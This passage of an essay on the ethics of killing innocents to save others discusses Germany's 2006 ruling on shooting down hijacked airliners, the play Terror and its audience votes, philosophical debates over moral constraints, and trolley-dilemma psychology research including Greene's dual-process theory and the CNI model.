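If 80 per cent of a population believe civilians should never be attacked and 60 per cent approve of attacking a city, at least 40 per cent must hold both views. The figures come from different surveys, so the true overlap may be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero. For people in the overlap, civilian immunity is a strong presumption that gives way when their own soldiers are at risk and nobody mentions an alternative or the law. Because it gives way, it is not a constraint in Anscombe's sense, and it has no fixed threshold in Walzer's sense because the number of victims hardly affects it. A minority reject the strike in every version. We cannot tell from the experiment how many of them would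 still refuse if the bomb saved two million soldiers instead of 20,000, since the researchers varied the harm and held the benefit constant.

In 2026 the United States was actually at war with Iran, and the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) found the public reluctant to risk ground troops and also troubled by moves that would increase Iranian civilian casualties. People had written roughly the same thing when Carpenter and Montgomery let them reject both options.

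## The German law on shooting down hijacked aircraft: one case, three questions

Germany's parliament tried to settle by statute when a government may kill innocent people to save others, whereas the argument over Truman's right to give his order began only after he had given it. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act, in force from January 2005, let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with its passengers on board. Thirteen months later the Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void.

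### What the law allowed

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* traces the law to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in Frankfurt in January 2003. An armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled above the banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed to telephone the United States. After making the call, he landed and did not resist arrest.

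Under the Act, the air force first had to observe a suspicious aircraft and try to warn and reroute it. If that failed, pilots could force it off course, make it land, threaten to use force or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) allowed them to shoot it down only if the circumstances showed that somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. Only the defence minister, or the minister standing in for him, could give the order. The section did not specify how many lives had to be at stake, or require that more people be in danger on the ground than in the air.

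Six frequent flyers brought a complaint, arguing that the Act allowed the state to deliberately kill victims of a crime. The court let them sue immediately because they could not reasonably be expected to wait until the air force had shot at them.

### Why the court struck it down

One of the court's two grounds had nothing to do with ethics. The judges held that the German constitution, the Basic Law, did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief at home. They also objected that the Act would usually let a single minister make a decision that belonged to the whole cabinet. These defects were enough to void the section even for a plane carrying only terrorists.

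The case became famous because the court relied on human dignity, which Article 1 of the Basic Law declares inviolable and which the state must "respect and protect". Parliament may limit the right to life by statute, but not in a way that violates dignity. To judge whether dignity is violated, German lawyers use the object formula, which draws heavily on Kant and forbids the state to turn a person into a mere object of its action. The court reasoned that the hijackers already treat the passengers as objects, and that a state that shoots down the plane does the same, because the passengers can do nothing to escape the decision and are "killed as a means to save others".

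The judges then rejected the main arguments for shooting. One was that passengers accept the risk of being shot down when they board, which the court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers become part of the weapon. The court answered that this view treats human beings as parts of a thing.

A harder argument was that the passengers are doomed anyway, so shooting down the plane shortens their lives by only a few minutes. The court replied that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however long that person has left. It added that people on the ground usually cannot know that the passengers are doomed. An airline pilots' association had testified that interceptor crews can see little of what is happening on board, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain speculation until the end. The passengers might also overpower the hijackers.

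The court accepted that the people on the ground also have a right to the state's protection. But it held that the state has wide discretion over how to protect people and may use only constitutional means. The state can pursue that goal in many ways, but its duty not to kill innocent people rules some of them out. Because this duty is a constraint, the judges never compared the number of people in the plane with the number below. In 2006, the legal scholar Oliver Lepsius summarized their answer to whether security may override individual lives as "definitely not".

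The court found no violation of dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only attackers, because attackers can turn back at any time and the state holds them responsible for their choices. It limited the ruling to operations outside a state of war. It also declined to decide whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives for a state facing destruction, since the Act dealt with crimes and accidents rather than attacks on the state's existence. Someone who wanted a threshold like Walzer's could argue that this undecided question leaves room for one.

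### What the critics said

The court's word "means" does not fit the case well. In the surgeon's case, we tested whether the victim was used as a means by imagining the victim gone. If the passengers vanished from the hijacked plane, the missile would save the people on the ground just as well, so their deaths are a side effect of destroying the plane. In this respect the pilot is much more like the bystander who diverts the trolley than like the surgeon. Anscombe, who called the bombing of Hiroshima murder, accepted that an air force may attack an arms factory knowing that some innocent people will die.

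The judges seem to have meant something broader, that the state decides for the passengers, without asking them, that they will die for others. But a bystander who diverts a trolley makes the same decision for the man on the side track. Anyone who accepts the broader test has to condemn the bystander or explain why he may do something the state may not. The court could offer such an explanation, because it was ruling on what a government may authorize in advance, not on what a private person may do in an emergency.

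Some criminal lawyers have defended the argument about doomed passengers. Schulze Zurmussen (2026), in *Ferdinand von Schirach*, describes a minority view that the equal value of lives forbids ranking one person above another but does not forbid counting lives. Most who hold this view would allow a killing only if it saves more people and those killed were already beyond rescue. The state would then be giving up on them because it can no longer protect them, not because they deserve less protection. Some add that a person with seconds to live cannot expect others to die so that he may have those seconds.

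This reasoning seems to let a surgeon take the organs of a patient who will die within the hour. Its defenders answer that the passengers and the people on the ground face the same danger, while the dying patient has no connection with whatever threatens the people who need the organs. That is a real difference, but it isn't clear why sharing a danger should make killing someone easier to justify. Even writers who accept the principle doubt that officials could often establish that the passengers could not be saved. Most German commentators reject the principle itself, as does the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court. In 1988 it ruled on the case of a man whose acquaintances had convinced him that a "Cat King" would destroy millions of people unless he killed a particular woman. The court held that even a danger to millions could not have justified the killing.

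According to the Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*, Clemens Binninger, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, complained that after the judgment Germans might have to watch a plane fly into a building. Frank Hofmann, a Social Democrat, was dismayed that the court had accused him of ignoring the dignity of the people on board. Binninger was predicting an outcome, but the court's reasoning was about what the state does, so the judges could accept his prediction and still rule as they did.

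### The audience's verdict

The court expressly left open how the criminal law should treat someone who shoots anyway, and Ferdinand von Schirach, a defence lawyer turned writer, based his play *Terror* (2015) on that question. In the play, terrorists steer an airliner carrying 164 people towards a stadium with 70,000 inside. Lars Koch, an air force major who knows the 2006 judgment, shoots it down against orders and stands trial for 164 murders. He argues that the passengers had only minutes to live, and that if a state never shoots, terrorists will always take innocent people with them. The prosecutor replies with the court's arguments, and a passenger's widow describes how the people on board were trying to stop the hijackers. The audience then votes on the verdict, and the actors perform the ending it chose.

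Most audiences vote to acquit. During the London run, Lyric's *Guilty. Not Guilty. What's already been decided…* gave the worldwide totals as 201,705 votes for "not guilty" and 129,156 for "guilty", or 61 per cent to 39. By November 2025 the play's website had recorded 603,129 theatre-goers at 123 theatres in 32 countries, and more than 60 per cent of the votes in Germany were for acquittal. Von Schirach told The Theatre Times that acquittal is the first impulse because people choose the lesser evil in ordinary life. He was surprised that 40 per cent accepted the prosecutor's complicated case.

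The television audience voted "not guilty" by a much larger majority. Franzetti (2016), in *Das (Fernseh-)Spiel mit der Terrorangst*, reports that 6.88 million people watched the film on the German channel ARD on 17 October 2016 and that 609,045 of them voted, 86.9 per cent for "not guilty". The share was the same in Austria and 84 per cent in Switzerland. Only about one German viewer in eleven voted, and the voters were self-selected, so the figure is not an estimate of German opinion. The gap between the theatre and television votes could have many causes, including a popular actor in Koch's role, the few minutes that viewers had to vote, and recent terrorist attacks in Paris, Brussels and Nice.

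Lawyers objected more to the question than to the verdict. Thomas Fischer, then a presiding judge at the Federal Court of Justice, wrote that the film misinformed viewers about the law and left out the decisive issue. Heribert Prantl, a journalist who had been a judge and a prosecutor, complained about the "indecently short" time for voting and pointed out that a real court can convict someone and still give a light sentence.

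A German criminal court asks first whether the defendant's act fits the definition of an offence, then whether anything justified it, and then whether the defendant is to blame. A justified act is lawful, whereas an excused act is unlawful but the person who committed it does not deserve punishment. Legal writers recognize an unwritten excuse for people who kill to save others in a desperate conflict of conscience, although the courts have never settled whether it exists. Schulze Zurmussen shows that the play hardly touches this excuse and never explains the difference between justification and excuse. The play's presiding judge asks at various points whether Koch broke the constitution, what justice demands and whether he is guilty. Schulze Zurmussen thinks a real court would probably, though not certainly, convict him and would spend most of its time on the excuse.

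### Three questions in one vote

The vote combined three questions: whether the law may authorize shooting down the plane, whether shooting it down is right, and whether the pilot deserves punishment. A person can answer no to the first, yes to the second and no to the third without contradiction.

The law has to cover future cases, and officials will apply it with little time and poor information. Suppose 164 people are on board, *N* people are in danger on the ground, and *q* is the chance that the plane will reach its target if nobody shoots. Shooting kills 164 people for certain, while waiting kills 164 + *N* people with probability *q*. Someone who counts every life equally should shoot if *q* is greater than 164/(164 + *N*). For a stadium of 70,000 people, the threshold is about 0.23 per cent, so a 1 in 400 chance would be enough. For an office building with 300 people inside, it is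 about 35 per cent.

These figures make such a law dangerous even by a consequentialist's standards. An official who thinks the chance is one per cent when it is a tenth of one per cent will shoot down an airliner by mistake. A consequentialist may well prefer a law that forbids such orders without exception, and still think Koch did the right thing if he was sure about the danger. She may then refuse to punish him because he acted to save tens of thousands of people, or insist on punishing him to deter other pilots from doing the same on weaker evidence.

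Deontologists can separate the questions too. Someone who thinks Koch committed a terrible wrong may still excuse him, because few people could have watched the plane approach the stadium and done nothing. Another person may think he did right but should go to prison, because a soldier who overrides a constitutional ruling should bear the legal consequences. The table compares some answers people have given.

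| | May the law authorize it? | Is shooting right? | Does the pilot deserve punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court, 2006 | No, if innocent people are on board | Not addressed | Expressly left open |
| Prosecutor in *Terror* | No | No | Yes |
| Viewer who votes "not guilty" | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The vote therefore does not show that most of the public reject the court's judgment. Schulze Zurmussen treats a vote to acquit as approval of what Koch did, but "not guilty" was also the only choice for viewers who thought he did wrong but should not spend his life in prison. The organizers could have found out how many viewers held this view by asking each question separately.

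Franz Josef Jung, the German defence minister, had raised the same difficulty before the play was written. In September 2007 he told the magazine *Focus* that he would order a hijacked aircraft shot down if there were no other way to protect citizens. He justified this by appealing to an emergency that takes precedence over statute. Opposition politicians accused him of announcing that he would breach the constitution, and Thomas Wassmann, chairman of the association of fighter crews, advised pilots to disobey such an order.

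Jung could consistently have said that no law may permit the shooting, that he would nevertheless think it right, and that he hoped for mercy afterwards. His mistake was to announce in advance that he would order it. He could not then be excused as someone overwhelmed by a crisis, because his promise was a policy, one that would have restored section 14(3) without a vote in parliament. Anscombe similarly distinguished a person who gives way in a real emergency from one who decides beforehand that executing the innocent is open to discussion.

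The court's other panel later disagreed with the part of the 2006 ruling on military weapons and called in the full bench, which allowed the armed forces to use such weapons within Germany in emergencies of catastrophic proportions (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2012). That removed one objection to section 14(3), but the objection that it violates the passengers' dignity remained, and parliament has not tried to revive the section.

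Parliament has taken up the law again because of drones. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), added a section 15a that lets the armed forces use weapons against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the bill on 26 February 2026 (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026), and the upper house followed in March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026).

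The court had said in 2006 that shooting down an aircraft with nobody on board raises no dignity problem, so the opposition argued on other grounds. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the Left party objected that the bill exceeded the limits on using soldiers at home and that shooting down a drone loaded with chemical or radioactive material would not remove the danger. The Greens voted against the bill because they thought it would change almost nothing.

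### Why not minimize violations?

The hijackers are about to murder 70,000 people, which would violate the dignity of every one of them. If violating dignity is as bad as the court says, it seems that the state should prefer 164 violations to 70,000. Consequentialists who rank outcomes by the number of dignity violations will raise this objection, though those who care only about deaths don't need it. Anyone who thinks the court's values should lead it to the opposite conclusion may raise it too.

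In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utilitarianism of rights", which tells people to minimize the total number of rights violations. He asked how concern for a right could forbid one violation that would prevent several others. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler accepted permissions, such as a parent's permission to save her own child, but could find no good rationale for constraints. In a later article, he traced the difficulty to a principle most people accept, that if one option achieves a goal better than another and nothing else is at stake, it is rational to take that option. Someone who thinks murders are terrible but refuses to commit one to prevent five appears to break this principle.

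Nozick's own answer was that each person has a separate life, and no larger being loses the passengers and gains the spectators, so the spectators' survival does not compensate the passengers. But the spectators also have separate lives, which the hijackers are about to take, so his answer does not settle whose separateness should decide the matter. Nozick also asked whether one may fire on an aggressor's tank with an innocent person strapped to its front, a case that resembles the hijacked plane, and admitted that he was tiptoeing around the issue.

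Frances Kamm gave an influential reply in articles from 1989 onwards and in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996). She asks us to consider what people are permitted to do to one another, as well as what happens to them. If morality allowed anyone to kill one person to prevent five murders, everybody, including the five, would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose. If morality forbids such killing, everybody is less violable. The five whom the murderers kill still have this status, because their murderers did something that nobody may do to them. On this view, a constraint expresses a status that killing cannot remove, so adding up the killings overlooks the constraint's purpose.

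Thomas Nagel adopted the idea in *Personal Rights and Public Space* (1995), where he treats rights as part of a person's standing and not as a means to a good result. The German court described dignity in a similar way, writing that nobody can lose it and that only the respect owed to it can be violated.

Shelly Kagan objected that another status sounds equally flattering. If people must kill one to save five, then each of us is someone whom others may not leave to die merely because rescue requires a killing. He asked why being inviolable should matter more than having this other status. A related complaint is that Kamm and Nagel seem to argue that we are inviolable because it would be better if we were. Nagel acknowledged that this is an odd form of argument. He replied that morality concerns how people should regard one another, so the value of regarding people as inviolable could be evidence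 that they are.

The reply removes the appearance of contradiction, because someone who thinks of dignity as a status can refuse to minimize violations and still recognize how terrible they are. But it does not by itself show that the pilot may not shoot. Kamm thinks a bystander may turn the trolley, so inviolability as she understands it allows some killings. We still need an argument that firing at the plane is more like using the surgeon's patient than like turning the trolley, and the test for means suggests the opposite.

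### Constraints as something to maximize

Another way to deal with the puzzle is to accept Scheffler's principle and change the goal. In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), James Dreier argued that almost any moral theory can be stated as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, if the ranking of outcomes may differ from person to person. A deontologist can then say that Koch should produce the outcome that is best relative to Koch, and that an outcome in which he kills innocent people ranks very low for him. Dreier concluded that the important division is between theories that give everyone the same aims and theories that do not. Douglas Portmore developed the approach in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). He wanted to keep the appealing idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best available outcome, without telling the surgeon to kill.

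Suppose Koch ranks outcomes by *d* + *wk*, where lower is better, *d* is the number of innocent people who die, *k* is the number he himself kills now, and *w* is the extra weight he gives to a killing of his own. If he shoots, the total is 164 + 164*w*. If he holds fire, it is 70,164, because the passengers die either way. He should hold fire if *w* is greater than 70,000/164, or about 427. A consequentialist who counts everyone equally sets *w* at zero. A threshold deontologist chooses a large *w*, and an absolutist compares *k* first and uses *d* only to break a tie. We count only the people Koch kills now in *k*, because otherwise he would have to shoot down one airliner today to prevent himself from shooting down two tomorrow.

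Campbell Brown showed in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the method has formal limits. If consequentialism requires a single ranking for everybody, as many consequentialists think, then the method cannot translate any constraint of this kind. Even if the ranking may vary from person to person, some theories cannot be translated. A ranking of a finite list of options always has at least one at the top, so at least one option always counts as right. Nagel's moral blind alley, in which a person does wrong whatever he does, therefore has no translation. Someone who thinks Koch would be guilty whether or not he fired cannot express this by saying which outcome is best.

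A single ranking also has to give consistent answers when the options change. In an example from Joe Horton, you can rescue one or both of two children from a collapsing building, but you would lose both arms either way. Many people think you may refuse or save both, but may not save just one, since saving the other as well would do you no further harm. Yet if only one child were there, you would be free to save that child or refuse. The ranking must then place refusing level with saving one child, which contradicts the judgment that in the first case refusing is allowed and saving just one is not.

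The translation helps the two sides understand each other up to a point. It answers the charge that people who accept constraints are irrational, since they too can choose whatever best serves their goal. For a threshold deontologist, it also puts the disagreement in a form the two sides can discuss. They can ask whether 427 is too high a weight, and whether the weight should be the same when the plane carries three people. With three people aboard, Koch would hold fire only if *w* were above about 23,000.

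The translation also changes what the deontologist was saying. He thinks the killing ranks low for Koch because it is wrong, but the translated theory reverses that explanation. Mark Schroeder has objected that "good relative to Koch" has no clear ordinary meaning. If so, the consequentialist, who meant simply good, may accept the formula without being given a reason she recognizes. The two would then be using "better" in different senses, as the human and the Martian did with "wrong".

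Suppose, too, that Koch's wingman is about to fire. On the formula, Koch should be glad, because 70,000 people will live and he will have killed nobody. Kieran Setiya argued in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) that people who accept a constraint against killing usually hope that other people won't kill either. If he is right, the ranking gives the correct verdict on Koch's own act but misdescribes what he cares about. And when an absolutist adopts the ranking, the 70,000 lives only break ties, so a consequentialist who cites them gives him no more reason to fire than she did before.

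## The trolley experiments: whether people divide into two camps

The votes on Lars Koch show what theatre audiences wanted done with him, but not how they reasoned. Psychologists have spent more than twenty years trying to find out how people reason about such choices, mostly by asking them about runaway trolleys. In these questions, called sacrificial dilemmas, harming one person would save several others. Many researchers label anyone who accepts the sacrifice a utilitarian and anyone who refuses it a deontologist. But a large share of people accept one sacrifice and refuse another that saves just as many lives, so the labels do not divide the population into two camps, each offering reasons that the other cannot use.

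### Switch, loop and footbridge

Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in a 1967 article on abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its familiar form in articles from 1976 and 1985. In the switch case, you can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five workers onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you are standing next to a very large man on a bridge over the track. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley and save the five.

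A consequentialist who counts only lives would act in both cases, and someone who thinks that nobody may ever kill an innocent person would act in neither. In most studies, the majority would pull the lever but not push the man. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, points out that no strict version of either approach produces this combination of answers. The doctrine of double effect can produce it, because pushing the man uses his body to save the others, while pulling the lever would save them even if the siding were empty.

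The largest survey of these cases, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Each visitor judged the switch case, the footbridge case and a third case, the loop. In the loop case, you can divert the trolley onto another track, where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. You use his body but do not have to touch him. On average across the countries, 81 per cent of visitors accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

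Because every visitor answered all three questions, these averages limit how large the two camps can be. At most 51 per cent can have accepted both the switch and the footbridge sacrifices, and at most 19 per cent can have refused both, so at least 30 per cent must have given different answers to the two.

The loop case helps to show why. Someone who applied the doctrine of double effect strictly would treat it like the footbridge, since both plans need the victim. But support fell by only 9 points between the switch and the loop, and by another 21 between the loop and the footbridge. Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is intended, but having to push somebody also seems to matter a good deal. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested this by repeating an American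 experiment in 45 countries. The experiment varied whether the killer uses physical force and whether he intends the death. People in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries all judged a killing by physical force less acceptable. The American experiment had also found that force matters more when the killer intends the death, but this result held up clearly only in the Western group.

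The order of the three cases is better established than the percentages. Visitors to the website chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men. The share who would push the man, 51 per cent, is higher than in most older studies, possibly because younger people accept the sacrifice more often. Americans accept all three sacrifices much more often than people in China or Japan, although each of these countries is near the extreme for its region.

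### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene uses a dual-process theory of moral judgement to explain why people respond differently to the switch and footbridge cases. In his account, the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a fast, automatic emotional response against doing it, while a slower, deliberate process counts the lives and favours pushing him. The thought of pulling the lever provokes no comparable emotional response, so the deliberate process usually prevails. Greene calls the answers that favour saving more lives "characteristically utilitarian" and the refusals "characteristically deontological". If he is right, people who argue about such cases talk past each other partly because one side is defending an emotional response and the other a calculation.

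In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas. Cases of harming someone up close, like the footbridge, produced more activity in areas they associated with emotion, while cases like the switch produced more in areas associated with working memory. People who approved of an up-close killing also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome something first. In 2004 the team found that, in the same kind of dilemma, an area linked to abstract reasoning and self-control was more active when people accepted the killing than when they rejected it. Another group reported in 2007 that six patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in emotion were more likely than other people to approve of pushing the man.

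Greene's team then tried to interfere with the slow process in a 2008 experiment. While judging the dilemmas, some people also had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed the answers that accepted the killing but not the refusals, as the theory predicts. But it did not make people accept the killing less often. Other researchers found that people who had to answer quickly accepted such killings less often.

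Quinlan and Cohen argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (December 2025) that almost none of this evidence holds up. The 2001 scans compared types of dilemma, so they could not show that accepting and refusing a killing depend on different parts of the brain. The 2004 scans did compare answers, but the brain areas involved take part in many tasks, so activity in one does not reveal which task a person is performing. The pattern in reaction times came largely from a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5 per cent of people approved of the killing, and it disappeared when a later team removed those dilemmas. In a study of more than 1,400 people, neither a distracting task nor time pressure changed how often they accepted the sacrifice.

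Another experiment asked people to give their first reaction immediately and then to answer again after thinking. About 74 per cent of the pairs of answers accepted the sacrifice both times, and only about 11 per cent changed from refusing to accepting. So roughly seven in eight of the pairs that ended in acceptance had also begun with it. If counting lives took effort, most of them should have begun with a refusal.

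Quinlan and Cohen also object to how researchers label the answers. A researcher who calls a refusal deontological has to assume that people reason in only two ways, that each way always produces the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of a sample would pull the lever, the researcher concludes that half are utilitarians, but the same result would appear if everyone had answered at random. Quinlan and Cohen ask defenders of the theory to name a result it rules out.

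The critics have a harder time explaining away the result from patients with brain damage, although some read it as evidence against Greene's account. Cohen has developed a rival theory in which people use a single process. They estimate the value of each option, with some error, and choose the one that seems better. In this theory, their reluctance to push the man is a bias against acting. The model predicts choices and response times precisely, but it does not explain why people have the bias, and a deontologist would say they have it because pushing him is wrong.

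### Outcomes as a common currency

Greene argued, mainly in *Moral Tribes* (2013), that moral feelings evolved to help people cooperate within a group by making selfishness feel bad. These feelings are little use when two groups disagree, he thought, because each group's way of life has shaped its sense of what is obviously right. He compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which work well for familiar scenes, and a manual mode. He concluded from his theory that people should switch to manual for problems that neither evolution, culture nor experience has prepared them for, such as climate change or global poverty.

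In manual mode, Greene thinks, people from any group can ask which policy would make lives go best, counting everyone equally. Everybody cares about happiness and suffering, so outcomes can serve as a common currency between groups whose other values conflict. He offers this as a workable basis for agreement, without claiming to have found the moral truth. He is suspicious of appeals to rights, which he thinks often let people present their feelings as non-negotiable facts.

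The philosopher Selim Berker argued in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans add nothing to Greene's case against deontology. Greene's argument needs the premise that it makes no moral difference whether a killer pushes his victim or pulls a lever. Brain scans cannot establish that premise, and anyone who accepts it can conclude without them that people who treat the two cases differently are making a mistake. Greene can reply that experiments at least reveal which details people respond to, since few people would cite the use of their own muscles as their reason for judging the cases differently.

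It also isn't clear which of the two answers is mistaken. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, set out several versions of Greene's argument and find that the strongest sound version shows only that people's judgements are going wrong somewhere. People may be too sensitive to physical contact on the footbridge, or too insensitive to the killing when a lever keeps it at a distance. If they are too insensitive, the utilitarian answer is the unreliable one. Greene acknowledged both possibilities and decided between them by relying on his claim that utilitarian judgements come from the manual mode.

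The philosopher Guy Kahane objected to that claim. He argued that most of Greene's dilemmas pair a counterintuitive utilitarian answer with an intuitive deontological one, so they cannot show whether people think harder because an answer is utilitarian or because it is counterintuitive. In other cases, the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. Most people feel that they may lie to spare someone great harm, and it takes effort to insist on the truth, as Kant did with the murderer at the door. When Kahane and his colleagues scanned people judging both kinds of case in 2012, the differences in brain activity depended more on whether an answer was intuitive than on whether it was utilitarian. Kahane and Nicholas Shackel had also asked five professional philosophers to classify a widely used set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's. Fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a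 deontological answer.

Even if Greene were right about the psychology, his common currency would not settle the disputes where people need it most. He is probably right that nearly everyone counts lives when no constraint applies, and the 81 per cent who would pull the lever are evidence for this. But someone who holds a constraint does not regard it as a quantity, so she cannot exchange it for a number of lives without giving it up. She would judge a vaccination programme by its outcomes, but not the surgeon's act. Telling her that both sides should use this currency means asking her to judge as the consequentialist does, which is what they were arguing about.

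### One answer, two tendencies

Someone who refuses to push the man may care a great deal about the rule against killing, or very little about the five. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski tried to separate these two explanations in 2013 with a method called process dissociation. They wrote each dilemma in two versions. In one, the harm prevents a greater harm, as when smothering a crying baby keeps soldiers from finding and killing a group of hidden townspeople. In the other, the harm does no good overall, because the danger to the townspeople is much less serious. Someone who judges by outcomes will accept the first harm and reject the second, while someone who judges by a rule against harm will reject both.

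The method assumes that a concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability *U*. When it does not, a rule against harm decides with probability *D*. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

- Rejection of harm that does no good = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*
- Rejection of harm that does more good than it causes = (1 − *U*) × *D*

The outcome score, *U*, is the first rate minus the second. The rule score, *D*, is the second rate divided by 1 − *U*. Suppose Anna rejects harm in 80 per cent of the cases where it does no good and in 50 per cent of those where it does. Her outcome score is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her rule score is 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. The table compares her with three other invented people.

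| | Rejects harm that does no good | Rejects harm that does good | Outcome score | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Ben | 55% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Carla | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Dan | 20% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.20 |

An ordinary trolley study includes only cases where harm does good, so it would not distinguish Anna from Ben. It would also class Carla and Dan as equally utilitarian, since both accept such harm 80 per cent of the time. Carla accepts it because it saves people, but Dan accepts harm just as readily when it does no good.

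Conway and Gawronski found that the rule score and the outcome score do not behave like opposite ends of one scale. People who said being moral was an important part of who they were tended to score higher on both. People with more empathy had higher rule scores, while those who enjoy thinking had higher outcome scores. A distracting task lowered the outcome score but not the rule score, which seemed to support Greene. These results are much easier to explain if most people feel both considerations to different degrees than if each person feels only one.

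### Consequences, norms and a preference for inaction

Process dissociation cannot distinguish a person who opposes harm from one who prefers not to act. Participants judge an act in every dilemma, so someone who always refuses to act gets an outcome score of 0 and the maximum rule score of 1, even if they have no view about killing.

In 2017 Gawronski and his colleagues introduced the CNI model to deal with this. It has three scores, each from 0 to 1, for sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). Estimating them requires both dilemmas in which a norm forbids an act and dilemmas in which a norm requires one. For instance, a government may have a duty to rescue a kidnapped citizen, but the ransom would fund weapons that kill many others. Someone who follows the norm will pay the ransom, while someone who prefers inaction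 will not.

The model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C*, the person does whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability *N*, the person follows the norm. If the person does neither, they do nothing with probability *I* and act with probability 1 − *I*. The chance of reaching the last step and acting is *r* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). The table shows how often people would act if *C* were 0.30 and *N* were 0.40, for two values of *I*.

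| Type of dilemma | Chance of acting | *I* = 0.60 | *I* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids the act, which does more good than harm | *C* + *r* | 47% | 38% |
| A norm forbids the act, which does more harm than good | *r* | 17% | 8% |
| A norm requires the act, which does more good than harm | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *r* | 75% | 66% |
| A norm requires the act, which does more harm than good | (1 − *C*)*N* + *r* | 45% | 36% |

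Only the first row resembles the trolley cases. Support for the sacrifice falls there from 47 to 38 per cent because people have become more reluctant to act, though they care as much about consequences and norms as before. A researcher who looked at that row alone might wrongly conclude that they cared less about saving lives. The model is more than a relabelling of the data, because people's answers could contradict it. It implies that better consequences raise the chance of acting by the same amount, *C*, whether a norm forbids the act or requires it.

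People became less willing to act when Gawronski's team gave them a distracting task, but they did not become less sensitive to consequences. The team also made some questions more personal by asking people what they would do rather than what was acceptable. On Greene's theory, this should strengthen the emotional response behind deontological judgement. People became more reluctant to act and less sensitive to norms. The two kinds of question differ in other ways too, so the team could not be sure that personal involvement caused both changes, but neither change was the one Greene's theory predicts.

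Dale and Gawronski consider whether Greene could count the preference for inaction as the deontological response, since inaction never breaks the rule "do no harm". That would explain the results for personal involvement. But in another experiment, putting people in a good mood lowered their sensitivity to norms without changing their preference for inaction. Greene's defenders had explained such mood effects by saying that happiness weakens the emotional alarm. To account for both results, they would have to link the alarm to the preference for inaction in one experiment and to sensitivity to norms in the other. Dale and Gawronski conclude that psychology gives us no good reason to trust utilitarian judgements more than deontological ones, but they do not argue that it favours deontology.

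Quinlan and Cohen think that process dissociation and the CNI model have the same flaw as the simpler studies. Both assume that anyone who decides by outcomes will favour the larger group. A person who miscounts, or who thinks that one child's life is worth more than five adults' lives, gets a low score for consequences although she considered only outcomes. This is a good reason not to read *C* = 0.30 as a measure of how often people weigh outcomes. But Dale and Gawronski say that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not the mental processes behind them. Read that way, the score still measures how much more often people act when acting does more good than harm.

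### What else the answers reflect

In a 2011 study, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro asked college students to judge sacrificial dilemmas and complete personality questionnaires. Students with more psychopathic or manipulative traits, and those who felt that life had little meaning, were more likely to accept the sacrifice. Bartels and Pizarro warned that researchers who treat every acceptance as a utilitarian judgement may credit people with concern for the general good when some of them merely don't mind hurting others. They did not conclude that utilitarians are psychopaths.

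Process dissociation partly confirms the warning. Conway, Greene and two colleagues reported in 2018 that people with antisocial traits tend to have lower rule scores, not higher outcome scores, so they answer like Dan in the table. They also found that self-described consequentialist philosophers are especially likely to accept the sacrifices, so the answers do reflect moral theory in people who have one.

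The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, measures two attitudes that a utilitarian ought to combine. One is acceptance of "instrumental harm", such as harming an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. The other is support for "impartial beneficence", such as the view that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life. In the general public, the two attitudes are only weakly correlated. People with psychopathic traits tend to accept instrumental harm and reject impartial beneficence. Trolley cases test only the first attitude, while Greene's common currency relies mainly on the second, because it requires people to count strangers' lives equally with their own.

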